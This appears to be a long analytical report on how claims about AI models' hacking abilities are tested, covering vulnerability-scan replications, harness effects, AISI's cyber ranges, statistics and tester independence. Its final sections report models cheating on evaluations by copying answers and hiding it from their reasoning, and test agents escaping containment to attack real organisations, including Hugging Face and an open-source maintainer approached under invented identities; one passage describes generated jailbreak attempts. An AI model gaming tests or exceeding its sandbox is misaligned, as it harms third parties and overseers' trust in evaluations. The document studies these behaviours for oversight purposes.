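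Six models given the file with the 26-year-old error each found it in at least two of three runs. The error was still unpublished, so the models couldn't have recalled it from memory.

Fort therefore showed that a very cheap system can find new bugs in an operating system without being told where to look. This doesn't prove that the scan would have turned up Anthropic's flaw. Fort argued that it would, because the scanner treats each file separately and had already found the flaw when given the file that contains it. But someone who reads only the top 30 or 40 of several hundred findings will see a flaw only if it ranks that high, and Fort didn't say where this one ranked. Fort also didn't report trying the scanner on the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw. Using the models for all the scans and tests cost less than $100, not counting the time people spent on review.

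### A rerun on local models

A security researcher who writes as clearbluejar and sells a course on building such tools ran Fort's scanner unchanged with two open-weight models small enough to fit on a single home graphics card. *System Over Model, Tested* reports that both models found the FreeBSD flaw when they scanned only the file containing it, but neither reported it when they scanned the surrounding directory of about 50 files.

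With Google's Gemma model, the scanner flagged 157 suspected flaws and approved 30. The known flaw wasn't among them, because the model's analysis relied on a safety check that the code doesn't contain. With OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, the scanner approved 21 of 173 suspected flaws. It detected the known flaw, but its review rounds gave conflicting results, and it set the flaw aside with 46 other uncertain findings. Clearbluejar read all 30 of Gemma's approved findings and judged that only one was a real defect, unrelated to the known flaw. The GPT-OSS-20b list was similar.

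The misses were largely due to chance. Gemma found the flaw in all 17 further scans of its file, and GPT-OSS-20b approved the finding in 11 of 14 further reviews. The false alarms were a more lasting problem, occurring at a rate of 29 for every 50 files, which would produce about 20,000 across the whole kernel. Fort had reported only hundreds of surviving findings with a different model, so the rate must depend heavily on the model or on the code.

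Clearbluejar then added a filter that checks whether an attacker could reach each suspected flaw. This cut Gemma's list from 30 findings to five and the other model's from 21 to four. Since the real flaw wasn't on Gemma's list, clearbluejar ran it through the filter separately, and the filter kept it all five times. So no single run, from start to finish, produced a short list that included the real flaw. Clearbluejar also tested the filter on the same false alarms it was built to remove, so it may do worse on other code.

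| Test | What the model received | Runs that found the FreeBSD flaw | False alarms on the repaired code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, first study | The function and some context | 18 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| Semgrep, three leading models | The function | 24 of 24 | Not tested |
| Vidoc Security | The file, which the model divided | 6 of 6 | Not tested |
| Fort, second study | The file | 13 of 18 | 1 of 18 |
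| David and Gervais | Two files containing the flaw | 4 of 9 | Not tested |
| Semgrep, five models | The file | 2 of 40 | Not tested |
| clearbluejar | About 50 files | 0 of 2 | Not tested at this scale |

These tests used different models and scoring rules, but they show that the FreeBSD flaw is poor evidence that only an exclusive model can find serious vulnerabilities. None of the tests produced an exploit, so they don't undermine Anthropic's claim about exploits. They also provide little evidence about false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws probably lies in raising fewer false alarms and identifying more accurately which flaws matter.

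### Crediting the model with the harness's work

Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, show how easily a model can get credit for work done by the software around it. The researchers, most of them at Simula in Norway, wrote a program of about 550 lines, planted nine flaws in it and added some harmless code that looked dangerous. They built a pipeline around a model with only 1.2 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, and the pipeline found all nine flaws.

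The pipeline also contained pattern-matching rules, handcrafted test inputs and Address Sanitizer, the tool that confirms memory errors. When Riegler and colleagues removed the handcrafted parts and made the model write its own test inputs, it triggered none of the nine flaws. On a looser measure, which only required the model to point to a vulnerable line, it found two and classified one of them correctly. In the full pipeline, the only flaw credited to the model was one that a component without AI had already found. Reporting that "a tiny model finds nine flaws out of nine" would therefore have been very misleading about the model, even though it accurately described the pipeline's output.

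The 9 out of 9 is not a reliable measure of the pipeline either, because Riegler and colleagues improved the pipeline over five versions using the same nine flaws. One early version scored 100% because it read the answers from comments in the source code. On its own, the model pointed out between zero and four flaws, depending on the run. The study tested only one very small model, so it can't show how much a harness contributes to a powerful one.

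Their second experiment shows that the scoring method can also distort a result. Five copies of the small model wrote 225 jailbreak attempts against each of two older models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The attempts asked for explosives instructions, a phishing email or help with breaking into a computer. An automated judge scored 90 of the attacks on Claude (40%) as successes, but one of the researchers read all 90 responses and found no usable harmful content. The judge had often given credit to refusals that followed the requested format. For GPT-4o, the judge counted 137 successes, and the researcher agreed that 103 of those responses were harmful.

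The finding of zero comes from one person, who read each response once and kept no record of individual decisions. Three automated graders using a published scale rated between 2% and 12% of Claude's responses harmful. All three rated GPT-4o's responses harmful at least three times as often, so the difference between the models is better supported than the finding of zero. Riegler and colleagues did not repeat the test on current models.

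To separate the model's contribution from the harness's, a tester has to change one while keeping the other fixed. Galea Curmi and Wilde did this with four models on a real codebase whose flaws were not yet public. They compared a minimal prompt with a detailed one, then added a map of how the program's parts connect. The table gives the average number of confirmed security flaws per run.

| Model | Minimal prompt | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt and map | Cost per run, minimal and detailed prompt |
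|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 | $0.12 and $0.22 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 | $13 and $71 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 | $6 and $20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 | $100 and $108 |

Galea Curmi and Wilde emphasise that the detailed prompt and map together helped the weakest model, Gemma, most. Weighted by severity, Gemma's results improved by 86% and GPT-5.5's by only 2%. But with the detailed prompt alone, GLM-5.1 improved most. Its results more than doubled, but its costs rose fivefold and its rate of false reports doubled, so the better prompt may not explain all of the improvement.

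The choice of model still mattered a lot. GPT-5.5 with the minimal prompt found three times as many flaws as Gemma with the best harness, although each run cost about 400 times as much. Each combination was run only twice, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

Semgrep had the same problem when it tried to rank Mythos in *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026). Mythos found 20 of 144 known flaws of a single type and ranked 15th of 17. But Semgrep could run it only inside Anthropic's own security product, which searches for many types of flaw, and scored it differently from the other models. The harness can make a large difference, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol, which found 6.5 times as many of the known flaws in its best harness as in its worst. Semgrep acknowledged that it couldn't separate Mythos from its harness, so the ranking describes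 Anthropic's product and not the model. Semgrep also sells its own harness, which it left out of the ranking.

### What a fair replication requires

A fair replication starts from the same information as the original and aims for the same result. For the FreeBSD flaw, the system should get the source code, a machine to run it on and a general request to find a vulnerability. The harness may narrow the search, as Anthropic's did, but nobody should tell the system which file contains the flaw. If the vendor claimed a working exploit, the replication has to produce one too.

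The models also shouldn't have access to the answer. Training data from after April 2026 may include descriptions of the FreeBSD flaw, so testers can use models with older training data and cut off their internet access. An unpublished flaw, such as the 26-year-old error that Fort found, is a better choice.

Both systems should have the same budget, including the cost of failed runs. Anthropic's OpenBSD search cost almost $20,000, while David and Gervais spent about $150 on all 54 of their attempts. They gave each model three attempts per flaw, and even a model that succeeds half the time would fail all three one time in eight. Those failures are therefore weak evidence of what the same models would find with Anthropic's budget. A cheaper model can fairly make many more attempts for the same money, but those attempts will also produce more false alarms for people to check. The tester should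 report the hours of review separately.

Each system should examine both the vulnerable and the repaired code without being told which is which. The tester can then divide the rate at which the system reports the flaw in the vulnerable code by the rate in the repaired code. This ratio was 1.5 in Fort's first study and 13 for the scanner. The improvement is large but uncertain, because the scanner's ratio depends on a single false alarm. The tester should also count false alarms about other parts of the code, since they take just as long to check.

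The tester should decide on the number of runs in advance and publish all of them. Otherwise, a tester who hopes to debunk a claim could stop after a few failures, and one who hopes to confirm it could continue until a run succeeds. Clearbluejar's first two scans suggested that the small models couldn't find the flaw, and only the repeats showed that they usually could. The tester should also report real flaws other than the intended one, under a separate heading.

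Finally, the tester should vary the harness separately from the model. At a minimum, this means running the vendor's model and a public model in both the vendor's harness and one that someone else built. If the public model does as well as the vendor's in both harnesses, the vendor may have a good system but can't credit its success to a better model. In April only Anthropic and its partners could have run this comparison. Mozilla came close when it searched Firefox with both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, but it improved its harness in between. Rerunning Opus 4.6 in the improved harness, on the same version of Firefox, would have shown how much of the increase came from the new model.

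## Unseen challenges run by independent testers

AISI, one of the few outsiders able to run Mythos Preview in April 2026, tested the model on challenges that AISI had chosen. When an independent tester chooses and runs the challenges, the vendor can't pick targets that suit its model or leave out failed runs. But a good score is weak evidence of hacking ability if the model has already been exposed to the answers.

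### Keeping the answers away from the model

A model can pass a public test by remembering the solution, because its training data include published answers to old hacking exercises and working code for known flaws. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, therefore writes most of its challenges in-house. As in capture-the-flag contests, a model passes by finding a random string that can't be guessed, so no judge has to decide whether an attempt was good enough.

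OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model in September 2026, suggest how much a public test can overstate a model's ability. The security vendor Penligent reproduced them on its blog. Astra scored 100% on the public version of ExploitBench, a test built from patched flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, but only 39% on an internal version labelled June–August 2026. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to about 11%. Some of the drop may come from the models remembering the public flaws from training, and some from the newer flaws being harder. OpenAI could separate the two effects by testing both sets on an old model whose training ended before either set was published. If that model also did much worse on the newer set, the newer flaws are probably harder.

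Keeping tasks secret is the simplest protection, but they become less secret with use. Whenever a tester runs a task on a vendor-hosted model, the task passes through the vendor's computers, and the tester has to trust the vendor not to train on it. Tasks could also leak through the firms that build them. SpecterOps, a security firm that built ranges for AISI, also sells dozens of ready-made scenarios and designs others to order, according to its *Cyber Ranges for AI*. An AI company could practise on a ready-made scenario before a tester used the same one, so a custom design is safer.

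A tester can also use flaws that became public after the model's training ended, as SCONE-bench did with recent cryptocurrency thefts. These flaws are no longer unseen once a newer model trains on later data, so the tester has to keep replacing them.

If testers use a real system with no planted flaw, a model has no answer to memorise. In July AISI described a two-week exercise in which its staff used several models to search for faults in a staging copy of its own research platform. They found and fixed several real faults, including one that let an attacker impersonate other users. The drawback is that nobody knows beforehand how many faults there are, so if a model finds nothing, it may have missed something or there may have been nothing to find.

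Internet access also complicates testing. AISI gave GPT-5.6 Sol a live connection during one range test so that it could download tools as a human attacker would, and the model then acted outside the range, as OpenAI has described. Turning the connection off is safer and stops a model from looking up answers, but it takes away tools that a real attacker would have.

### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

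AISI has been testing models on hacking tasks since 2023. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. Each model got five runs per task and up to 50 million tokens. These tasks test one skill at a time, so the cyber ranges are better evidence about whole attacks.

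The 32-step range mentioned earlier, which AISI calls The Last Ones, runs from a first look around a corporate network to full control of it. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview finished the range in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit, so a higher limit would probably have produced more successes.

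AISI acknowledged that the range was easy because the model started with access to the network, faced no active defenders or defensive tools, and was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once inside them. The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. But it got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so the failure is little evidence of its skill with industrial equipment.

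In May AISI published results for a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

A product name alone can be a poor guide to which version was tested. Epoch AI attributes part of the public disagreement over Mythos Preview to this problem. Some people who thought it was barely better than GPT-5.5 were relying on tests of an earlier version, which was about as good as GPT-5.5.

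AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the office network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that SpecterOps helped to build it and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on cyber defence, reviewed the design. The designers of AISI's earlier ranges had left a weak route for the model to find. Zero Energy had no such route and followed many standard defensive practices, so any way through was one its designers had missed.

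AISI published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released two weeks before, solved the range in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished; an infrastructure fault cut a twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, though AISI thought more time, more tokens or different prompts might have helped. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before.

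Headlines featured the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Some articles also compared the five hours with five months of work by AISI. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, AISI spent those months building the test, so the comparison doesn't show how AI attackers compare with human ones.

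This is the strongest public evidence so far that a model can carry out a whole attack unaided, but AISI misconfigured the test and gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended. The models had no passwords or other login credentials, but AISI says they effectively began as attackers who already had a foothold. The test is therefore good evidence that they can move through a network, but poor evidence that they can break into one from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

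Zero Energy had automatic security controls but no security team to watch for and respond to intruders. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which left the models fewer ways in but less to search through. AISI says the test can't show whether a model would avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage on a live network. It still calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models may be more capable than a single range can reveal.

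OpenAI also switched off the cyber safeguards it applies in public use. That was the right choice for measuring what the models can do, but an ordinary customer might not be able to repeat the result. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI restricts the more permissive version to approved security users. OpenAI had already given GPT-6.2 Astra its highest danger rating for hacking, "Critical". One criterion for that rating is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. AISI said its results supported the rating.

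### What the NCSC added

In the NCSC's blog post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published the same day as AISI's results, Peter Haigh wrote that progress in AI changes the risks for every organisation. According to KBY Technologies' news article *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC advised organisations to take systems off the internet where they could and to patch the rest within hours. It also considered any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date.

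The NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that fall short of its basic security standards. It added that defenders could probably detect such attacks, and warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today.

In its post, the NCSC interpreted AISI's results from a range whose design it had reviewed. It did not run a second test, so an official who has already counted AISI's results should not count the post as separate confirmation of what the models can do. The NCSC's judgement is still useful because the agency knows far more than most observers about the state of British networks.

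The NCSC's forecast that open-weight models will reach similar ability during 2027 is less certain. The NCSC bases it on these models having recently trailed the best closed models by four to six months. In July AISI measured a similar gap but cautioned that it could not predict whether open models would repeat the sudden improvements of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### What ten attempts can tell

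Three successes in ten is an observed rate of 30%, but the model's true rate, the share it would solve over a very long series of attempts, could be quite different. A model with a true rate of about 7% would get three or more successes in ten attempts only one time in 40, and one with a true rate of about 65% would get three or fewer equally rarely. Statisticians usually treat any rate between those two as compatible with the result, and call the range a 95% confidence interval. The same calculation gives the following intervals for each of AISI's range results.

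| Range and model | Successes | Compatible true rates |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones, Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview (newer version) | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

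The doubling from three successes to six could easily be luck. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally able and nine of their 20 combined attempts succeeded, chance alone would split the nine at least as unevenly as three and six about 37% of the time. It would therefore not be safe to claim that the new version was twice as good. The Decoder's headline in May, about the first model to clear all of AISI's simulations, is safe because that claim requires only one success on each range.

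The average number of steps completed is more informative than the count of complete successes because it distinguishes an attempt that fails at step 30 from one that fails at step 5. But the steps are not equally hard, and a model that is stuck on one can't attempt later steps that depend on it.

One success is enough to show an official that an attack is possible, provided the trace shows that the model solved the challenge legitimately. A low success rate may not be reassuring either, because an attacker whose model succeeds 7% of the time has about an even chance of at least one success in ten attempts. Extra attempts cost only money in an undefended range, but on a real network each failure could alert the defenders.

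Failures prove much less. A model that failed all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of up to 31%.

The 12 successes in 12 runs rule out a low success rate on Zero Energy, but not on other networks. More runs by AISI wouldn't change that, because another company might not have made the mistakes that the models found in this network. To estimate what share of networks a model could take over, a tester would learn more from one attempt on each of 12 different networks than from 12 attempts on the same one, though at five months per range that would be expensive.

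### A larger test on real products

FrontierCyber, a test run by Irregular, has many more targets, with 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Each challenge has a goal that a tester can check, and Irregular plants no flaws. To succeed, a model may have to discover a new vulnerability or exploit a known one in a realistic set-up. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. If the challenges are independent, these results are compatible with success rates of roughly 32% to 45% for Astra and 11% to 20% for Sol, and the improvement is far too large to be chance.

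| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular predicted the difficulty of each challenge, but its predictions were not very accurate for these models. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. A vendor's claim to have solved "hard" challenges is therefore weak evidence unless the vendor also gives the success rates of other models or of people. The zeros in the last row are hard to interpret because Elite challenges have no planted flaw, so some may have no solution.

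Astra found a new flaw in a widely used database and exploited it to run its own commands on the server. It also took control of a browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had turned off the browser's content sandbox. Anthropic similarly left out the process sandbox in its Firefox test.

Irregular concluded that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, while AISI found that the same model beat a secured network in every completed run. These findings can both be right. A network has many machines and settings, and an attacker needs only one usable chain of mistakes among them, whereas a FrontierCyber challenge gives the model a particular product and goal. AISI's models also had their accidental head start. "Hardened" has no fixed meaning, so a reader needs to know which defences were present.

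Irregular used a separate set of smaller tasks to measure evasion, the ability to work without triggering monitoring systems. Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%, so Astra was apparently no better at hiding, even though it was much better at attacking. AISI's ranges could not have revealed this because they had nobody watching for attacks. The result gives some support to the NCSC's view that defenders would probably detect such attacks.

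### How quickly tests wear out

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. Hacking tests now become saturated within months. In May, even Mythos Preview took full control of the engine for only about half of the flaws in ExploitBench. By September, GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on the public version, Gooding reported in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

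David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that public hacking benchmarks were "totally saturated" by the end of 2025. Armadin's systems had beaten all of them within four weeks, using extra training and human expertise. Slater sells AI attack testing and benefits from the idea that standard tests are useless, but AISI's experience supports his claim. Irregular, Wiz and Vals AI have been developing replacements with more realistic goals, such as running code on a remote machine or reaching a restricted network.

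A perfect score on a saturated test can look like mastery when the tasks were merely old or easy. Two models with nearly perfect scores may also look equal when one is far better. Epoch AI found that the first benchmarks used to compare Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were almost saturated, and that the large gap in exploit-writing became visible only when harder tests appeared.

AISI ran into the same limit when it tried to measure the speed of progress. It measures a task's length by how long a human expert would need, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the figure was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted, but AISI couldn't say by how much. Only six of its tasks would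 take an expert eight hours or more, the longest would take 12, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

AISI limited the models to 2.5 million tokens per task and gave them a simple harness, because without the token limit they succeeded so often that it could not calculate a figure. These restrictions make models from different years comparable but understate what each can do. A policymaker can therefore use the figures to judge how fast ability is growing, but not what an attacker with a large budget could do today. The human times are also uncertain, since AISI timed experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

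AISI expected the Zero Energy range to remain difficult for some time, but two models solved it the first time AISI used it. It can still separate models by cost and speed. GPT-6.2 Astra needed about 40% of the money and 36% of the time that GPT-6 Astra did, a difference that pass rates don't show. Adding active defenders would make the range harder again and its results more relevant to most organisations. A classified test like those US agencies are building may stay unseen for longer, but outsiders couldn't check it.

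### Who controls the tester

AISI is part of the British government, so it doesn't need vendors' money, but it does need them to provide access to their models. In its index of posts, AISI calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI voluntary collaboration and also lists partnerships with Microsoft and Google DeepMind. A company that disliked AISI's findings could stop supplying unreleased models or versions with the safeguards switched off. AISI relied on both kinds of access when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before the launch. It could not have measured the model's underlying ability if OpenAI had left the safeguards on.

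This dependence also determines which comparisons the public gets. AISI had tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy by the time it published, so readers could not tell whether Anthropic's or Google's would have done better. AISI expects to test other companies' models later.

Some evidence suggests that AISI publishes results vendors would prefer it didn't. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. It has also disclosed failures in its own testing. Outsiders can't know what it has agreed to leave out, and it has an interest in alarming results, which make a testing agency look more necessary. But unlike a vendor, it gains nothing from making one company's model look better than another's.

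Irregular is less detached, since it works closely with OpenAI and Anthropic as well as with governments, and leading AI companies use its testing platform. It wrote that it had "worked with OpenAI" on the Astra assessment and thanked the company for its commitment to testing. It didn't disclose who paid, or whether OpenAI could edit the text or block its publication. Alongside praise, the assessment reports unfavorable results, including the unsolved Elite challenges and the flat evasion score. But a firm that wants to be hired again has a reason to be tactful, and readers who don't know the terms of the work can't tell how much this affected the wording.

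The security company XBOW tested Mythos Preview with a team of ten experts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that in XBOW's tests the model missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when it also had the source code. XBOW also criticised the model, rating its judgement of whether commands were safe only "mediocre", and found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money. Anthropic's own reports in April did not include such a comparison.

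Testers can have ties to each other as well as to vendors. AISI and Irregular have worked together on how large a token budget a hacking test needs, and SpecterOps quotes a thank-you from AISI on the page where it sells its cyber ranges. Agreement between testers who share methods is weaker evidence. A test report should state who paid, who supplied the model and on what conditions, who chose and built the challenges, and whether the vendor could delay, edit or block publication.

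## Complete records of what the model did

A pass in a capture-the-flag task shows that the model submitted the right string, but not how it got the string. The trace shows how, so it can reveal that the model passed without solving the challenge or failed for reasons unrelated to its ability.

### What a trace contains

A complete trace covers the run in order from the first prompt to the last result, including anything a person typed or changed. Many systems now pass parts of a task to extra copies of the model, called sub-agents, and a trace that leaves them out may omit most of the work. *Transect* (2026), which describes software for analysing long runs, points out that reviewers can inspect only what the original logs contain. Before the run begins, a tester therefore has to decide what to record.

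The trace is usually the only way for an outsider to learn whether the model solved the task or looked up the answer, whether a person gave it a hint, and whether it contacted machines outside the test. It also helps show whether a model failed because it was weak or because its tools were broken. According to *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), confirming that a model's tools worked throughout a test almost always requires the transcripts. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a paper by AISI, CAISI and other testers, includes a small program for this check, which lists every command that failed because the software wasn't installed. A model that failed because it lacked a standard scanning tool may have scored below its actual ability.

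A trace is less useful for detecting memorised answers, because a model can recall one without running any command that would give this away.

### An invented run

Suppose a model's task is to break into a small web server and retrieve a hidden string. The trace contains more information than the score sheet, which records only that the model passed in 46 steps.

| Steps | What happened |
|---|---|
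| 1–9 | The model examined the server and decided to attack the login page |
| 10–27 | It tried 14 attacks on that page, and all of them failed |
| 28 | An engineer told the model to try the password-reset page |
| 29–41 | The model attacked that page but never got in |
| 42–44 | It searched the web for the name of the task and found a former contestant's solution, including the string |
| 45–46 | It submitted the string |

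The string was correct, so the scoring program worked as designed. But a vendor that cited this run as an unaided break-in would be wrong, because a person helped and the model never broke in.

In a second run of the same task, the server crashes at step 3, every later command times out, and the model fails. The scores alone give a success rate of 50%. A reviewer with the traces would count the first run as a failure, discard the second, and repeat the task with a working server and no internet access.

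### How often models cheat

In late 2025 CAISI built an AI tool to search its old transcripts for cheating, and people checked each successful case it found. On Cybench, the public set of tasks that Anthropic also used for Mythos Preview, two OpenAI models had found answers online in four runs. Another test, CVE-Bench, requires a model to use a particular known flaw to produce some effect on a server, but several models produced the effect by other means, such as overloading the server. The scoring programs had counted all of these runs as passes. CAISI also found its own mistakes, including a solution it had accidentally left in a file the models could read.

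*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) found much more cheating. The researchers, who work at the security company Dreadnode, ran 22 models on 23 Cybench tasks with web access, repeating the tasks under three sets of instructions. An AI judge read every trace, a second program searched for signs the judge had missed, and people settled the remaining disagreements. In this table, the pass and solve rates for the two stricter sets of instructions are calculated from the published counts.

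| Instructions | Tasks with attempted cheating | Passes | Passes without cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule against cheating | 33.0% | 41.5% | 26.1% |
| A plain rule | 18.6% | 42.2% | 36.0% |
| A rule with a threat of automatic failure | 8.5% | 36.6% | 34.4% |

When no rule forbade using the search tool, 37.1% of all passes involved cheating, and 21 of the 22 models tried it. A copied answer is not evidence for or against hacking ability, even if "cheating" is a harsh word for using a tool that nobody had forbidden.

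Kouremetis and colleagues concluded that cheating had inflated scores by up to five times. That figure comes from GPT-5.4, which passed ten tasks but solved only two without cheating. When it was given a plain rule against cheating, it solved nine legitimately, and Claude Opus 4.8 went from eight legitimate solutions to 20. Both models could do most of what their original scores implied, but had taken shortcuts when they were available. A tester who discards every pass that involved cheating can therefore underrate a model. It is better to close the shortcut and run the task again. Each model tried each task only once under each set of instructions, so small differences between results could be luck.

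In July 2026 AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that all five models it examined had tried to cheat in hacking tests. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When AISI later asked the models about their behaviour, they described it as wrong less than half the time, and they often hadn't mentioned it in their written reasoning. Reviewers therefore need the commands the model ran as well as its explanations. AISI reads the transcripts behind all its published capability results, including the range scores, and knows of no successful cheating in them, but acknowledges that it could have missed some.

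Reading traces is slow, and AI reviewers make mistakes. The judge that Kouremetis and colleagues used tended to miss signs of cheating in transcripts longer than 100 messages. An automated judge in an experiment by Riegler and colleagues made the opposite error, counting refusals as successful jailbreaks. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends telling the AI reviewer what the intended solution was, which made CAISI's own tool considerably more reliable.

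The need for this work varies with the model. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8%. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Two models with the same test score could therefore have earned it in very different ways.

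Gray Swan's percentages can't be used to correct a hacking score, because its scenarios are ordinary tasks and cheating depends heavily on the set-up. In the Dreadnode study, adding a short rule cut Opus 4.8's rate of attempted cheating from 65.2% to 8.7%.

### Tests that reached real organisations

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that models under test had targeted real organisations. The models had either got around the controls meant to contain them or used internet connections that the testers had left open.

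In OpenAI's case, agents were attempting ExploitGym, the test of 898 fixed flaws on which Anthropic had reported results in May, when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company discovered the break-in after a security alert on 19 July about unusual use of credentials. A team inside OpenAI had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant it was, and nobody put the evidence together for almost two months.

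The scores would not have revealed the intrusion. Most of the agents involved had already obtained the correct string by cheating. They kept going because they believed the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores. The missing check also makes an ExploitGym score hard to interpret unless the vendor says whether anyone checked how the model got each string.

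The records also showed that some of the tasks were probably faulty. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other came from that group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received impossible tasks. A model's failure on such a task isn't evidence that it lacks ability.

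AISI also learned of its case from a security alert on 28 July about data leaving a test machine. AISI's *Incident Report* says staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and stopped all the runs within an hour. They then reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, accounted for 17 of the 19 actions and 43 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to win over the maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

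A score on this test depends on whether the agent reaches its goal, so it would have shown none of this. The transcripts also helped AISI judge the cause. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. But agents behaved the same way in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six test runs in which Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it on. Anthropic had received no alert, and found the intrusions by searching the records of 141,006 of its own test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. Two of the organisations had not noticed the intrusions, and Anthropic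 had not yet reached the third, so without those records the intrusions might never have been discovered.

Anthropic discovered a gap in its own search because an outsider asked for the records. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR to inspect, it found a set it had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude read the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

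In July, Anthropic wrote that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It later said that what the models had written did not justify such a strong claim. To test the explanation, it restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the trace and changed the evidence the model saw. Clearer signs that the targets were real made the model more willing to admit possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A trace is therefore better evidence of what a model did than of why it did it, and a reviewer who wants to know why also needs access to the model.

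### Why vendors withhold traces

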